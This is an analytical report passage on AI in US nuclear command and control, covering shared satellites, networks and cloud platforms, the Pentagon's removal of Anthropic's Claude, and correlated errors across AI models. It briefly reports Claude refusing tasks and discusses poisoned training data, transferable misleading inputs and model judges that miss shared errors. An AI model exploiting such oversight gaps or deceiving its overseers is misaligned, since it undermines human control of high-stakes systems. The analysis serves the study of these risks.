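In September 2025, Shanahan wrote that there was no evidence that any nuclear state intended to integrate AI directly into its NC3 systems or its formal decision-making procedures. He thought indirect integration, through neighbouring intelligence and conventional systems, was "all but certain". In June 2026, Scharre and Depp said that nuclear uses were "clearly taking a back seat" at the Pentagon. Yet the Federation of American Scientists' *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Risks* (2026), which summarises a February 2026 meeting of over 60 specialists, treats it as established that AI is "already integrated into components of NC3".

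Much of this disagreement comes from counting different things. The Federation's list of eight kinds of use runs from weapons research to launch orders, and it includes surveillance that also serves conventional forces. The Federation says that AI systems "are used" for situation monitoring, but for the other seven kinds, including planning, maintenance and support for presidential decisions, it describes what AI may or can do. Scharre and Depp were answering a question about priorities, and a department can give low priority to something it is already doing.

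Shanahan's statement is harder to reconcile with the record if taken literally. Six months earlier, Neuman had said that AI "has to be part of" the next generation of NC3, and Cotton had told Congress about adopting machine learning in the nuclear systems architecture. Both statements are evidence of an intention to use AI in NC3. Shanahan quotes Cotton's testimony, so he probably meant something narrower by "directly", such as letting a model judge whether an attack is under way or control a launch order. No public evidence contradicts that claim.

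By September 2026, Shanahan's emphasis had changed. In *Lt. Gen Jack Shanahan Remarks on Mitigating the Risks of AI Integration*, Shanahan (2026) told an audience in Washington that advances in AI over the past year had made the risks worse. He argued that the most consequential risks may come from AI that has no authority over the weapons but changes what commanders believe and speeds up their decisions. If he is right, an inventory limited to official NC3 systems would miss many of the most important risks.

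Public evidence indicates that missile warning systems have long used rule-based software and that NORAD now uses machine learning for data fusion. No public source documents the use of a foundation model anywhere between the warning sensors and the launch order. Because of secrecy, this is only weak evidence that none is used there, particularly since officials describe several projects without naming them.

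### The case for using AI

Some supporters want AI in almost every part of the system. Chris McGuire, a former State Department expert on nuclear arms control, told ChinaTalk that "no AI in NC3" is a "profoundly wrong" summary of the policy he had helped to write. He would keep the decision to use nuclear weapons with the President and use AI everywhere else, especially in early warning. Cotton argued for AI because STRATCOM receives more data than people can get through, terabytes of which would "otherwise hit the floor."

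The benefit of fewer false tracks could be large. In the earlier example, a single alarm meant only about a 1 per cent chance of attack. Suppose that a filter removes nine false alarms in ten but also discards 1 per cent of true ones. An alarm that survives the filter now means about a 9 per cent chance of attack, but the chance of missing an attack roughly doubles, from 1 to 2 per cent. These numbers are invented, and whether such a filter is worthwhile depends on the real ones.

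A filter of this kind would have helped with only some of the serious alarms of 1979 and 1980. It might have recognised the falling rocket body, but it would probably have accepted the exercise data as real, because the simulation was designed to look like missiles. It could not have caught the errors from the faulty chip, which corrupted messages downstream of the sensors.

Agahi describes another use, closer to the chip problem, in which a program could learn what normal sensor readings look like and alert operators to unusual patterns that suggest a malfunction. In May 1967, software with access to solar observations might have identified the Sun as the cause of the radar noise sooner than the forecasters did. But some faults have simpler remedies. After 1980, GAO recommended comparing each outgoing message with the data that went into it. An ordinary rule can do this, and it is much easier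 to test than a learned one.

Automatic rerouting would be valuable if an attack destroyed part of the network, because software could try many paths faster than an operator. But it can choose only among routes that exist and that its map of the network shows correctly. In 1961, switching among SAC's telephone lines would not have restored contact, though a program that also controlled radio links might have.

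The most common argument for AI is that it would give leaders more time, or "decision space" as Cotton called it in Air & Space Forces Magazine's *AI 'Will Enhance' Nuclear Command and Control, Says STRATCOM Boss* (2024). His example, preparing options in minutes, would help most in a crisis that lasts hours or days. When missiles are already in flight, AI could shorten the assessment and the briefing, but it cannot slow the missiles or let a radar detect them over the horizon. Saving even one minute would be significant against a submarine-launched missile.

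The President might not get that minute, because commanders could use faster processing to present an assessment sooner and expect a faster answer. At the Federation's meeting, one panellist argued that delay can calm a crisis because it leaves time for diplomacy and other human contact. A tool that saves time is safest if procedures reserve that time for checking and deliberation.

There is very little public test evidence for any of these benefits. The main published figure comes from The New Republic, which reported that Rhombus Power's prediction product made about 32,000 predictions in 2023 and that 25,000 of them, or 78 per cent, were accurate. That percentage means little unless we know what the predictions were about, because a program that predicted every day that no nuclear attack would occur would have been right every time. Even if the figure meant that the product detected 78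 per cent of attacks and gave false alarms 22 per cent of the time, one of its warnings would multiply the estimated odds of an attack by only about 3.6, compared with 990 for the sensor in the earlier example.

Nobody has published error rates for the systems closest to nuclear warning, or a comparison with the software they would replace. Specialists at the Federation's meeting thought testing was falling behind the development of new uses. While promoting AI in 2024, Cotton also called for research into "cascading effects of AI models", unexpected behaviour and the indirect ways AI might enter nuclear decisions.

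## Shared platforms, networks and suppliers

Armed forces buy satellites, data networks, computing services and AI models mainly for ordinary purposes, but the same products can carry or shape the information that reaches a president. If a warning channel and its backup depend on the same product, a fault in that product can disable both. The public evidence linking these products to nuclear command is good for satellites, weaker for data networks, and mostly indirect for software platforms and AI models.

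### Satellites with two jobs

According to the Atlantic Council, a think tank, NC3 relies on satellites for missile warning, communications that can survive an attack, and detection of nuclear explosions. Many of these satellites also serve conventional forces. For example, a fault in the infrared satellites would affect warnings to troops abroad as well as warnings of an attack on North America.

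James Acton, a physicist at the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, calls this mixing of nuclear and conventional functions *entanglement*. In *Escalation through Entanglement* (2018), he describes how it could turn a conventional war into a nuclear one. China or Russia might attack American warning satellites to stop them from helping American defences intercept conventional missiles. Washington could mistake this for the start of a nuclear attack, an error Acton calls *misinterpreted warning*. He also describes a *damage-limitation window*. A government that is losing its sensors may fear it will soon be unable to find the enemy's nuclear forces or intercept their missiles, and may decide to act while it still can.

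American policy gives some support to Acton's concern. The Pentagon's 2018 Nuclear Posture Review listed attacks on warning and command systems among the non-nuclear attacks that might lead the United States to use nuclear weapons. Entanglement could also deter attacks on the satellites, but only if the enemy knows which ones have a nuclear role and believes the threat. No war between major nuclear powers has tested either view.

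Using commercial satellites for NC3 would increase the infrastructure it shares with other users. Air Force budget documents from 2024 include about $68 million for research into "leveraging emerging commercial-based technologies" for NC3, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine. Commercial satellites could give orders more routes to the forces. In a SpaceNews opinion article, *Hybridizing nuclear command, control and communications systems puts space infrastructure at risk*, Shabbir (2026) warns against this trend. NC3 satellites began as classified government systems that designers insulated from outside influence. Robitzski (2026) summarises the objection in a SpaceNews newsletter: adding commercial satellites to NC3 blurs the line between civilian, commercial and military infrastructure. An enemy would then have more reason to attack a company's satellites, and an attack would also disrupt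 service for civilian users.

An enemy would find it hard to shoot down hundreds of satellites one at a time, but a nuclear explosion at high altitude could disable many of them. The Space Development Agency is building large constellations in low orbit for the Pentagon and plans to use some of the satellites for missile warning and tracking. Hays and Mineiro write in an Atlantic Council report that such an explosion could increase peak radiation in parts of the Earth's radiation belts by a factor of 1,000 to 10,000. They estimate that most or all low-orbit satellites without special protection would fail within weeks to months. In 2024, the agency's director said that its satellites would not have protection against such an attack.

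In the beta-factor model, the explosion is a shared cause of failure, and adding identical satellites does not reduce it. Because the satellites would fail over weeks, their loss would do little to hide missiles that arrive in half an hour. The greater danger is to later warnings and to control of the forces in a long war. SatNews (2026) reported that in January 2026 US Space Command announced quarterly classified wargames with commercial satellite companies on the use of nuclear weapons in space.

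### Joining the nuclear and conventional networks

*Joint all-domain command and control* (JADC2) is the Pentagon's effort to connect the sensors and weapons of all the armed services, so that any of them can use another's data. In July 2024, Lieutenant General Andrew Gebara, then responsible for nuclear matters on the Air Force staff, said that when he was a lieutenant, the Air Force had "a completely separate NC3 system". He now wanted NC3 to benefit from JADC2, particularly its ability to find another path when one fails. Budget documents likewise call for developing NC3 and JADC2 "in synchronization", according to Air & Space Forces Magazine.

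Whether adding a joint network makes orders more likely to get through depends on how independent the older dedicated links remain. Suppose, using invented numbers, that a dedicated nuclear link is unavailable 1 per cent of the time and the joint network 5 per cent. If the two fail independently and either can carry the order, both are unavailable only 0.05 per cent of the time (0.01 × 0.05). But if engineers save money by sending the dedicated link's traffic through the joint network's routing software, both paths fail whenever that software does. If the software causes all of the joint network's failures, orders cannot get through at least 5 per cent of the time, which is worse than with the dedicated link alone. No public document gives the real arrangement.

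The two networks also have different requirements. Hays and Mineiro argue that JADC2 can favour speed and experimentation but that NC3 calls for more caution. Gebara expected nuclear command to be much less automated than the conventional network and always to keep a human in the loop. Yet the Atlantic Council says the services are putting more effort into JADC2 than into NC3. It is also concerned that the Pentagon's new satellite architecture may give nuclear requirements too low a priority. The Space Development Agency's communications satellites are meant to be the backbone of the joint network, but they lack protection against a high-altitude nuclear explosion.

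Golden Dome, the planned US missile defence system, would also use the same warning data. Space Systems Command's *Space Force's Space Based Interceptor Program to Counter Growing Speed and Maneuverability* announces agreements with twelve companies, worth up to $3.2 billion, to develop space-based interceptors and demonstrate a first capability in 2028. Some would attack missiles while their engines are still burning, a boost phase that lasts only a few minutes for an ICBM. Golden Dome will need a command system that turns satellite and radar data into tracks and assigns interceptors to them. The announcement does not describe that system, and Space Systems Command has declined to release more information for security reasons.

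If the same tracking software supplied both Golden Dome and NORAD, one false track could launch interceptors and also appear as evidence of an attack. If the software missed a missile, both systems could miss it. This scenario is hypothetical, but there is a good reason to keep their tracking software separate. Wasting an interceptor is much less serious than losing a city, so missile defence, like warnings to troops abroad, can tolerate more false alarms in return for speed than a decision to launch nuclear weapons can. A single alarm threshold would therefore be wrong for at least one of them.

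### Software platforms and cloud services

The Pentagon began Project Maven in 2017 to analyse military video with AI. The project led to the Maven Smart System, a platform run by the software company Palantir. *Pentagon stops using Anthropic AI tools after blacklisting company, BBC told*, a BBC report republished by MyJoyOnline, describes the system as the Pentagon's main platform for organising intelligence and other data. A fault in it could therefore affect many commands and types of analysis at once.

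The connection with nuclear decisions is indirect. Shanahan, Project Maven's first director, argues that its computer-vision models can amplify the effect of other information that shapes such decisions. For example, Maven might wrongly indicate that mobile missile launchers had left their base. If an analyst included this in a briefing, a president who later received a missile warning would already expect an attack. In the earlier Bayesian example, this raises the starting odds, so the same warning looks more convincing. The president might never learn that the original report came from AI. Shanahan recommends that officials disclose any use of generative AI in assessments that support nuclear options. He does not claim that NORAD uses Maven to assess missile warnings, and his argument does not depend on it.

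A civilian outage shows how one fault can spread through a shared platform. On 19 July 2024 the security company CrowdStrike sent a small configuration update to Windows computers running its software. CrowdStrike's *External Technical Root Cause Analysis* (2024) explains that the update used 21 input values but the program supplied only 20. When the program tried to read the missing value, it read memory outside its limits and crashed Windows. Earlier updates had not exposed the mistake because they accepted anything as the 21st value.

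CrowdStrike withdrew the update after 78 minutes, but many of the crashed computers could not download the correction, so people had to repair them by hand. Microsoft estimated that the update affected 8.5 million devices, fewer than 1 per cent of all Windows machines. CrowdStrike reported that about 99 per cent of its Windows installations were back online by 29 July, ten days after the update. An organisation that ran the software on both its main and backup computers could lose both at once, however far apart they were.

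Amazon's *Summary of the Amazon DynamoDB Service Disruption in the Northern Virginia (US-EAST-1) Region* (2025) traces the Amazon Web Services outage of October 2025 to a program that kept the network address of a database service up to date. For safety, Amazon ran three independent copies of the program in separate groups of data centres. One copy fell behind and replaced a newer set of addresses with an old one. Another copy then deleted the old set during routine cleaning, which left the address record empty, so customers' software could no longer find the database.

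Engineers restored the record in just over two and a half hours. But Amazon's own system for starting new virtual servers relied on the same database and did not return to normal until about 14 hours after the outage began. The outage also affected many customers who had never chosen to use that database, because other services they used depended on it.

No public evidence shows that either outage reached NC3, which does not run on a public cloud in Virginia. But both show how software can spread a fault to computers that were supposed to be separate, even at companies with capable engineers and money for backups. In both cases, recovery took much longer than correcting the original mistake. If a missile warning system were down for only the 78 minutes CrowdStrike took to withdraw its update, the outage would still last more than twice an ICBM's flight time.

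### Dependence on one AI company

The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, is the clearest case of dependence on a model supplier. Until early 2026, Claude was the only AI model authorised for classified use, according to Fortune (2026). The military mainly used it to sift large numbers of intelligence reports, a source told CBS News (*Internal Pentagon memo orders military commanders to remove Anthropic AI technology*). Palantir had built Claude into Maven, and the military was using it in the war with Iran.

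Anthropic wanted its contract with the Pentagon to rule out mass surveillance of Americans and fully autonomous weapons. The Pentagon insisted on using Claude, Anthropic's model, for "all lawful purposes". According to a Washington Post report cited by Exchange Monitor, the argument came to a head over whether the military could use Claude to shoot down an ICBM heading for the United States in a hypothetical nuclear attack. This is the closest the public record of the dispute comes to a decision to launch nuclear weapons, though it concerns missile defence.

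On 27 February 2026 President Trump told federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's products, and Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth announced that he would designate the company a supply-chain risk. On 6 March the Pentagon's chief information officer, Kirsten Davies, gave commanders 180 days to remove the products. Davies told them to start with systems for critical missions such as nuclear weapons and missile defence, according to The Star's *Pentagon opens door to exempt Anthropic use beyond 6-month ramp-down, memo says* (2026). This does not show that Claude was in any nuclear weapons system, because the order could include systems that did not use Anthropic's products.

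Removing the model was slow. Later that month, Capacity's *Replacing Claude could take 18 months, Pentagon users warn* (2026) reported that the system was already deeply embedded. Davies reissued the order on 2 April and moved the deadline to 29 September. The Air Force did not issue its own instructions until 21 May, according to Breaking Defense's *Air Force pushing contractors to purge Anthropic by Sept. 1* (2026).

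Contractors also had to find out where they were using Claude. Software companies often build on each other's products, so a customer may not know that an application sends queries to Anthropic. Strategic Air Command (SAC) had a similar problem in 1961, when it rented several telephone circuits without knowing that they all passed through the same place.

Accounts differ on how quickly Maven stopped using Claude. The Pentagon's technology chief, Emil Michael, told reporters on 10 September that about 90 per cent of the work had moved to other models and that everything on Maven had moved "months ago" (Vincent, 2026, *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October*). But several people familiar with the matter told the BBC that the department was still using Claude in late September, including for operations against Iran. Michael had reason to present the change as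 smooth, and the BBC's sources were mostly anonymous. Both accounts could be partly true if some users kept access after the main systems had switched.

In early October the Pentagon announced that it had stopped using Anthropic's products, just over seven months after Hegseth's order. By 1 May the administration had already agreed with xAI, Google and six other technology companies to use their models and services on classified systems, according to Harris and Cho in *US Federal Government And Anthropic*.

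The legal position is still unsettled. The government had issued designations under two laws. On 27 August, a California judge ruled for Anthropic on one of them, but on 25 September the federal appeals court in Washington upheld the other by two votes to one, which lets the Pentagon keep excluding the company (MeriTalk, *DOD Halts Use of Anthropic AI After Court Upholds Supply Chain Risk*). On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case (Morse, 2026, *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*), and the government opposed the request on 18 November (Foretek, 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*).

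Part of the appeals court's reasoning would apply to any AI supplier. The government had dropped its claim that Anthropic could manipulate the model after deployment, but the judges still found it sufficient that the company had trained the model and could in theory send updates, according to Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026). They also cited occasions when Claude had refused tasks, though Anthropic later resolved those problems. Steptoe's *D.C. Circuit Clarifies Scope Of Department Of War’s Exclusion Authority Under FASCSA* (2026) explains that the law did not require bad intent. OpenAI, Google and xAI also train and update their own models, so changing supplier does not remove this kind of dependence.

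A source close to Palantir told Scientific American that swapping one model for another is simple. The magazine found that rebuilding everything around the model is harder. Prompts, data formats, tests and users' habits may all suit the old model. Lauren Kahn, a former Pentagon official, made the same point about the delay, telling the BBC that these models "are not just plug and play".

Michael said Maven's users preferred newer versions of ChatGPT to Claude and found Grok faster than either. He gave no test results, so outsiders cannot judge how well the replacements did the same work.

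The military kept operating throughout, which shows that it could survive losing a supplier when it had months to prepare, but not what would have happened if access had stopped overnight. In a crisis, a replacement model would help only if the military had already connected it, tested it and trained people to use it. Michael called reliance on one model a mistake and proposed having several. That protects against losing one company, but if users can reach the models only through Maven, a fault in Maven cuts them off from all of them. Different models can also make the same errors.

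### A shared component is also a shared target

An attacker who can alter one widely used product may not need to break into each organisation that uses it. In a *supply-chain attack*, intruders tamper with software at or near its source, and customers then install it as a normal update. In 2020 investigators found that intruders had done this to SolarWinds' network-management software. SolarWinds estimated that fewer than 18,000 customers had installed the altered version, and the intruders chose a much smaller number to exploit. The victims included the US Department of Energy, whose National Nuclear Security Administration maintains the country's warheads. The department said at the time that the malicious software had reached only business networks, not essential national security functions.

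This is the best public example of both the danger of shared software and the value of separation. Intruders used shared software to get into an organisation responsible for nuclear weapons, but separation apparently kept them out of its most important parts. The department itself reported this while the investigation was still under way, so it is weaker evidence than an independent audit would be.

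AI may make such attacks easier, because a model that is good at finding software flaws could quickly search many widely used products. Defenders can also use AI to find flaws first, but they then have to distribute the fixes, and a country may be slow to update software in a warning system that must run continuously.

An intrusion could be dangerous even if it did no damage. Acton points out that spies who enter a warning network to learn about conventional operations may look exactly like attackers preparing to disable it. A government that found them during a crisis might assume they were attackers. This becomes more likely as conventional operations and nuclear command share more systems, because foreign intelligence services then have more reasons to enter them.

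### Isolated, old and varied

Some people think, with good reason, that these dangers are remote because NC3 is isolated, old and varied. A faulty update cannot spread automatically to a computer that has no connection to the supplier. In 2016, GAO reported that a system for coordinating nuclear forces still ran on a 1970s computer that used eight-inch floppy disks. No modern security company would have been updating that computer. NC3 also has at least 200 separate systems, by the counts given earlier. Gebara similarly said that NC3 is not one radio that can be mass-produced, because messages have to travel in different ways.

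Isolation from outside networks protects some parts of the command system better than others. A launch control centre can work with few outside connections, but a warning centre needs data from all over the world. People can also pass intelligence across any gap between networks by reading an AI-generated assessment on one computer and repeating it in a briefing. Isolated computers still occasionally need new software, which somebody has to carry in and check.

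The number of systems is a poor measure of variety because most of the 200 or more do different jobs. A bomber's radio, for example, cannot replace a missile-warning satellite. A count of the independent ways to do each essential job would be useful, but it is not public.

Modernisation weakens all three defences to some degree. The Air Force cannot maintain old equipment forever, so it is replacing it, and it replaced the floppy disks in 2019. Gebara's account of JADC2 shows that nuclear command is less separate than it used to be. Commercial technology and common standards make systems cheaper to buy and easier to repair, but also more alike.

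New equipment can make a system less reliable even if each component is more reliable than the one it replaces. Suppose each of two old links fails 1 per cent of the time and 2 per cent of failures have a shared cause. By the beta-factor formula, both fail together about 0.03 per cent of the time. Suppose the new links each fail half as often but use the same software, so that 20 per cent of failures have a shared cause. Both now fail together about 0.1 per cent of the time, more than three times as often as before, although a test of either link alone would show an improvement.

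Keeping floppy disks and other old equipment is also risky, because it breaks down, spare parts run out, and some of it was never designed to resist modern attacks. But the age and variety of the present system is no reason for confidence in its replacement. *Cyber Risk Across the U.S. Nuclear Enterprise* (2021) argues that limiting cyber risk may mean giving up some of the capabilities the military wants from modernisation. It also describes a large gap between senior officials' awareness of the problem and the work being done to fix it.

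## How AI can turn separate warning checks into one

Two warning channels can fail together because they share a platform or a supplier. AI can also turn two channels into a single check while all the equipment is working. This could happen if one model combined the satellite and radar data before anyone saw either, or if separately bought models made the same mistakes, so their agreement proved little. No public source documents either problem in a nuclear warning system, so the evidence comes from published outlines of the American system, from self-driving cars and from tests of commercial AI models.

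### One model between the sensors and the staff

According to Saltini and colleagues, the American system raises an alert only when at least two independent sensor systems detect a threat. The Pentagon's handbook describes a less strict arrangement, in which the second sensor is an aid to judgement. Saltini and colleagues also describe central processing hubs, where computers match satellite detections with radar tracks to filter out false alarms. They infer from open sources that AI will do some of this matching in future.

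The Federation of American Scientists' *Artificial Intelligence, and Nuclear Command, Control, and Communications* (2025) reports that participants in a workshop of 30 specialists counted early warning, where rule-based software already combines several streams of data, among the lower-risk uses of AI. They also concluded that AI is riskiest where the stakes are high, real data are scarce and people cannot easily check the result. A learned model that judged attack warnings within minutes would meet all three conditions.

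In a hypothetical case, sunlight reflects off high cloud above a missile field, and a warning satellite registers a bright spot. A few minutes later, a radar receives some weak echoes from space debris. The radar's own software would normally discard these echoes.

| Step | Separate channels | One fusion model |
|---|---|---|
| Satellite data arrive | Infrared software reports a possible launch | The model receives the raw infrared data |
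| Radar data arrive | Radar software discards the weak echoes and reports no missile | The model looks for a missile on the path that the infrared data suggest, and joins the weak echoes into a track (independence ends here) |
| Comparison | NORAD's staff see that the reports conflict | The model treats the two sensors as agreeing |
| Display | One possible launch, one clear radar | One missile track, "confirmed by infrared and radar", with a score of 97 per cent |
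| Call to the radar site | The crew confirm that their screen is clear | The crew see the same fused track and have no reading of their own |
| Assessment | The commander doubts the warning | The commander has little reason to doubt it |

The radar supplied data to the fusion model, but the satellite's mistake determined how the model interpreted them. Engineers may want a model to work this way, because knowing where to look helps a radar pick up a faint target sooner. But the radar's confirmation is then no longer separate evidence. The same design could also make the system miss a real attack, if the model had learned to rely on the radar and dismissed a true infrared detection because the radar showed nothing.

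Separate software could instead turn each sensor's data into a report that staff could still read, and the fusion model could then combine the reports. But merging the data earlier may improve accuracy, which gives designers a reason to do it. Cao, Jaber and colleagues (2026), in *Mining Cross-Modal Perception Gaps in Autonomous Driving*, tested systems that combine cameras with LiDAR, a sensor that measures distance with laser pulses. A system that combined finished results scored 66.7 on a 100-point scale of detection accuracy, while four models that merged the data earlier scored between 67.3 and 72.1. The systems differed in other ways too, so the timing of the merger may not explain the whole gap.

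Conventional software can also combine reports badly, but an engineer can read its rules and see how much weight it gives the radar. Cao and colleagues point out that the weights a learned fusion model gives each sensor cannot be audited this way. In 1979 officers exposed the exercise data within minutes because some sensor reports reached them on lines that bypassed NORAD's computers. They could not have done so if a fusion model had processed those reports too.

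### What a single score leaves out

In 2026, the Pentagon asked companies to propose space and missile threat software that would attach a confidence score to each alert. A score is quick to read, but very different situations can produce the same score.

Suppose a model expresses each sensor's evidence as a factor that multiplies the odds of an attack. If the factor is 10,000 for an infrared satellite and 0.1 for a radar, together they multiply the odds by 1,000. The satellite data is then strong evidence of an attack and the radar data is evidence against one, which might mean that the infrared equipment is faulty. Two factors of about 32 give the same total, but in that case both sensors provide moderate evidence of an attack. An officer who saw both factors would know to check the satellite in the first case, but one who saw only the combined score could not tell the two cases apart.

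The score is also hard to interpret unless the model is *calibrated*, meaning that about 90 per cent of the alerts it scores at 90 per cent turn out to be real. Weather forecasters can check their calibration because it rains often, but nobody can check a nuclear warning model against real attacks. Engineers would have to test it on a mix of simulated attacks and ordinary data, in proportions they chose. If half the test cases were attacks, a score of 90 per cent that was accurate in the test would greatly overstate the danger in daily use, when attacks are extremely rare.

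### Faults that fusion can find

Fusion can also expose a fault that separate displays would miss. If a radar's antenna slipped by half a degree, its screen would look normal because every track would still be smooth and plausible. A program that compared the radar's tracks with satellite data on routine space launches would find the same offset each time.

Research on self-driving cars shows that such comparisons can work. *Exteroceptive Sensor Faults in Autonomous Vehicles* (Possenti, Cianca and colleagues, 2026) reviews methods that detect when vibration or heat has shifted a sensor out of alignment. It also describes a system by Jin and colleagues that uses radar as a reference to diagnose faults in cameras and LiDAR, though they assumed the radar had no faults. With only two sensors and no trusted reference, a disagreement shows that something is wrong but not which sensor is at fault.

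Many fusion methods do not identify the fault. Possenti and colleagues explain that these methods reduce the influence of a degraded sensor, or replace its data, so that the output stays reliable. This is useful in a car on a foggy road, but in a warning centre it could hide the loss of a channel. The staff would believe they had two working sensors when the model was relying on one, and nobody would send an engineer to repair the other.

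A fault detector also needs examples of faults to learn from. Possenti and colleagues found that existing driving data mostly cover bad weather and include few hardware or software failures, so they wrote 94 routines that add artificial faults to camera, LiDAR and radar recordings. Developers of missile-warning software would probably have to simulate faults too, and their detector might miss any fault they had not thought to include.

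Cao and colleagues made it easier to inspect how much a model relies on each sensor by mapping how reliable the camera and the LiDAR are at each position around a car. They added this map to four existing fusion models. Accuracy rose by between 0.4 and 1.3 points in three of them and did not change significantly in the fourth. But they could build the map only because the driving data contained many real objects in known positions, and missile warning has no comparable record of attacks. The case for using fusion to find faults is therefore strongest for faults that show up during ordinary launches, and much weaker for faults that would appear only in a war.

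### Whether a second model would help

A government worried about relying on one fusion model could buy another from a different company. This protects against a mistake only if the two models fail on different inputs. Tests suggest that different language models often fail on the same inputs.

Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, measured how often two models that both got a multiple-choice question wrong had chosen the same wrong answer. Across 349 models and 12,032 questions, the average was 42 per cent, compared with about 13 per cent if the models had chosen at random. Across 71 models and a set of 14,042 questions, it was 60 per cent, compared with about 33 per cent at random. Models agreed more often if they came from the same company or had the same basic architecture. More accurate models also agreed more often, even when they came from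 different companies.

This statistic is only partly relevant to missile warning, because when the only possible answers are "attack" and "no attack", two models that are both wrong must agree. A buyer would need to know how often both models are wrong at once.

Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, used a measure that is closer to this. It compares how often two models agree with how often they would agree by chance, given their accuracy:

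κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

A κ (kappa) of 0 means that the models agree no more than independent ones would, and 1 means that they always agree. Their full version also takes account of how confident the models are in each answer. For plain yes-or-no answers from two models that each err with probability p, the formula implies:

P(both wrong) = p² + κp(1 − p)

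With p = 0.1 and κ = 0.5, both models are wrong 5.5 per cent of the time, compared with 1 per cent if their errors were independent. When errors are rare, even a small κ makes a large difference. With p = 0.001 and κ = 0.1, both models are wrong about 100 times as often as independent models would be. A β of 0.1 in the beta-factor model has nearly the same effect.

Goel and colleagues sorted 130 models into five groups by accuracy and compared each model with others in its group from different developers. The more accurate the models were, the more similar their mistakes tended to be. This suggests that the best models from two companies might be less independent than two weaker ones, though the weaker pair would make more errors overall. Question difficulty explained little of the trend. Errors in the answer key might explain some of it, because good models would all reject the key's wrong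 answers.

A follow-up with 38 models suggests that choosing dissimilar models reduces shared errors but does not eliminate them. In *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models*, Tieman and Markou (2026) used a file-compression program to measure how different two models' answers to open-ended prompts were. If compressing the answers together saves little extra space, the models have few patterns in common. They then counted shared wrong answers on ten other sets of questions, correcting for questions with an especially tempting wrong option. On a scale where 0 is the level expected by chance, the average was 0.167 for the least different pairs of models and 0.086 for the most different.

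Sorting the pairs by how much their answers differed in meaning produced nearly equal averages, 0.141 and 0.139. A buyer who read two models' answers and judged them quite different would therefore have learned little about whether the models would fail together.

Shared errors also weaken voting. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), at least one of 15 models gave the right answer on 98.4 per cent of the questions, but a majority vote was right on only 84.3 per cent. The best single model did better, at 90.5 per cent. If 15 models were each right 70 per cent of the time and their errors were independent, a majority vote would be right about 95 per cent of the time. In *Safety and accuracy diverge across deployment conditions in clinical large language models* (2026), all three models in a group sometimes gave the same wrong answer to a medical question, and this accounted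 for many of the groups' high-risk errors.

Forecasting is closer to what an intelligence analyst does. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) compares predictions by models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google on 568 questions. The models' errors had an average correlation of 0.77, where 1 would mean they rose and fell exactly together. Earlier research on human forecasters typically found 0.1 to 0.3. Some correlation is unavoidable, because an event that surprises everyone makes every forecast wrong in the same direction. The human figures also come from a different study, so the size of the gap is uncertain.

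A model used to check another can miss errors that both make. When Kim and colleagues had one model mark the answers of others, it overrated models less accurate than itself, because it marked wrong answers as correct when it had made the same errors. Goel and colleagues had nine models mark answers from 39 models. Each of the nine tended to give higher scores to models whose mistakes resembled its own, even after the researchers allowed for differences in accuracy.

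### What separately bought models share

Companies train language models on overlapping public text, build new models from common base models, and evaluate them on the same tests. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026) cites these practices as reasons to treat a vendor's label as weak evidence of independence. It also cites research in which mixing models improved reliability by less than half as much as would be expected if the models were independent. Developers also train one model on the output of another, a practice called *distillation*. According to *Three Ceilings* (2026), an audit by Kuai and colleagues linked distillation, shared training text and similar methods of fine-tuning to hidden similarities between model families.

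These connections are not always public. Kim and colleagues found that one model from Google and one from the company Writer were both wrong on about 22 per cent of the questions, and gave the same answer on 99.87 per cent of those. They knew of no public statement that the two models were related. A government that bought both would have had two suppliers but almost no protection against the models' errors. *The Honest Quorum Problem* (2026) therefore recommends measuring how far errors concentrate on the same wrong answer instead of relying on the number of providers.

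Experiments with image classifiers, which label pictures, suggest that varying the architecture or training method does little to stop models from making the same mistakes. Geirhos, Meding and Wichmann showed in *Beyond accuracy* (2020) that classifiers with different architectures tended to make mistakes on the same pictures. In *On the surprising similarities between supervised and self-supervised models* (2020), models that learned without human labels failed on the same pictures as models that learned with labels.

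Changing the training data had more effect than changing the architecture. *Partial success in closing the gap between human and machine vision* (2021) describes a test in which models with the same architecture, trained on two very different image collections, made less similar errors than models with different architectures trained on one collection. The suggested reason is that any sufficiently flexible model will find the same shortcuts in the same data, which might include recognising cows by the grass behind them. *On the Joint Interaction of Models, Data, and Features* (2023) adds some support, because models that had learned more features in common also tended to share more mistakes.

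Different kinds of AI models can, however, make different errors. In *Intriguing properties of generative classifiers* (2023), classifiers made from image-generating models had an error pattern closer to people's than that of ordinary classifiers. Two models that work on different principles may therefore provide better checks than two of the same kind. This fits Littlewood and Miller's argument about deliberately using different programming methods.

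Overlap between models also helps an attacker. An input that misleads one model often misleads others trained for the same task, so an attacker might not need access to the model a government uses. Someone who corrupted a widely used training dataset could affect several developers' models at once. A second model from another company may therefore offer less protection against deliberate deception than against an ordinary software fault.

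### Learning from simulated attacks

Developers can train missile-warning models on recordings of test launches, space launches and past false alarms. No recordings exist of a real nuclear attack with hundreds of missiles, decoys, jamming and nuclear explosions overhead, so developers would need a simulator to produce that data. They probably use simulated data, but public documents do not describe how anyone trains these models.

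The practice is common where real examples are scarce or secret. According to *Training robust anomaly detection using ML-Enhanced simulations* (2020), simulation is often the only secure way for government users to generate enough training data for unusual cases. The company behind that paper develops synthetic data, so it has an interest in the claim, but the reasoning is sound. *Training with synthetic data for drone detection in thermal imagery* (2026) is an example with infrared sensors.

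Simulators don't reproduce everything a real sensor would record. Engineers working on spacecraft that can approach other satellites lack real pictures for training, so they make artificial ones. *Current state of the multi-agent multi-view experimental and digital twin rendezvous (MMEDR-Autonomous)* (2026) acknowledges that a computer-generated scene will "invariably miss more obscure lighting effects". The engineers also photograph scale models under laboratory lights to reduce the problem. Sunlight reflected from cloud, an effect of this kind, caused a false alarm from a Soviet warning satellite in 1983.

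Suppose two companies train warning models on the same government simulator, which does not include that kind of reflection. Neither model would learn to recognise it. If officials then tested both models on scenes from the same simulator, both could score very well, and their agreement would look like independent confirmation. Real sunlight might later cause both to give a false warning at the same time.

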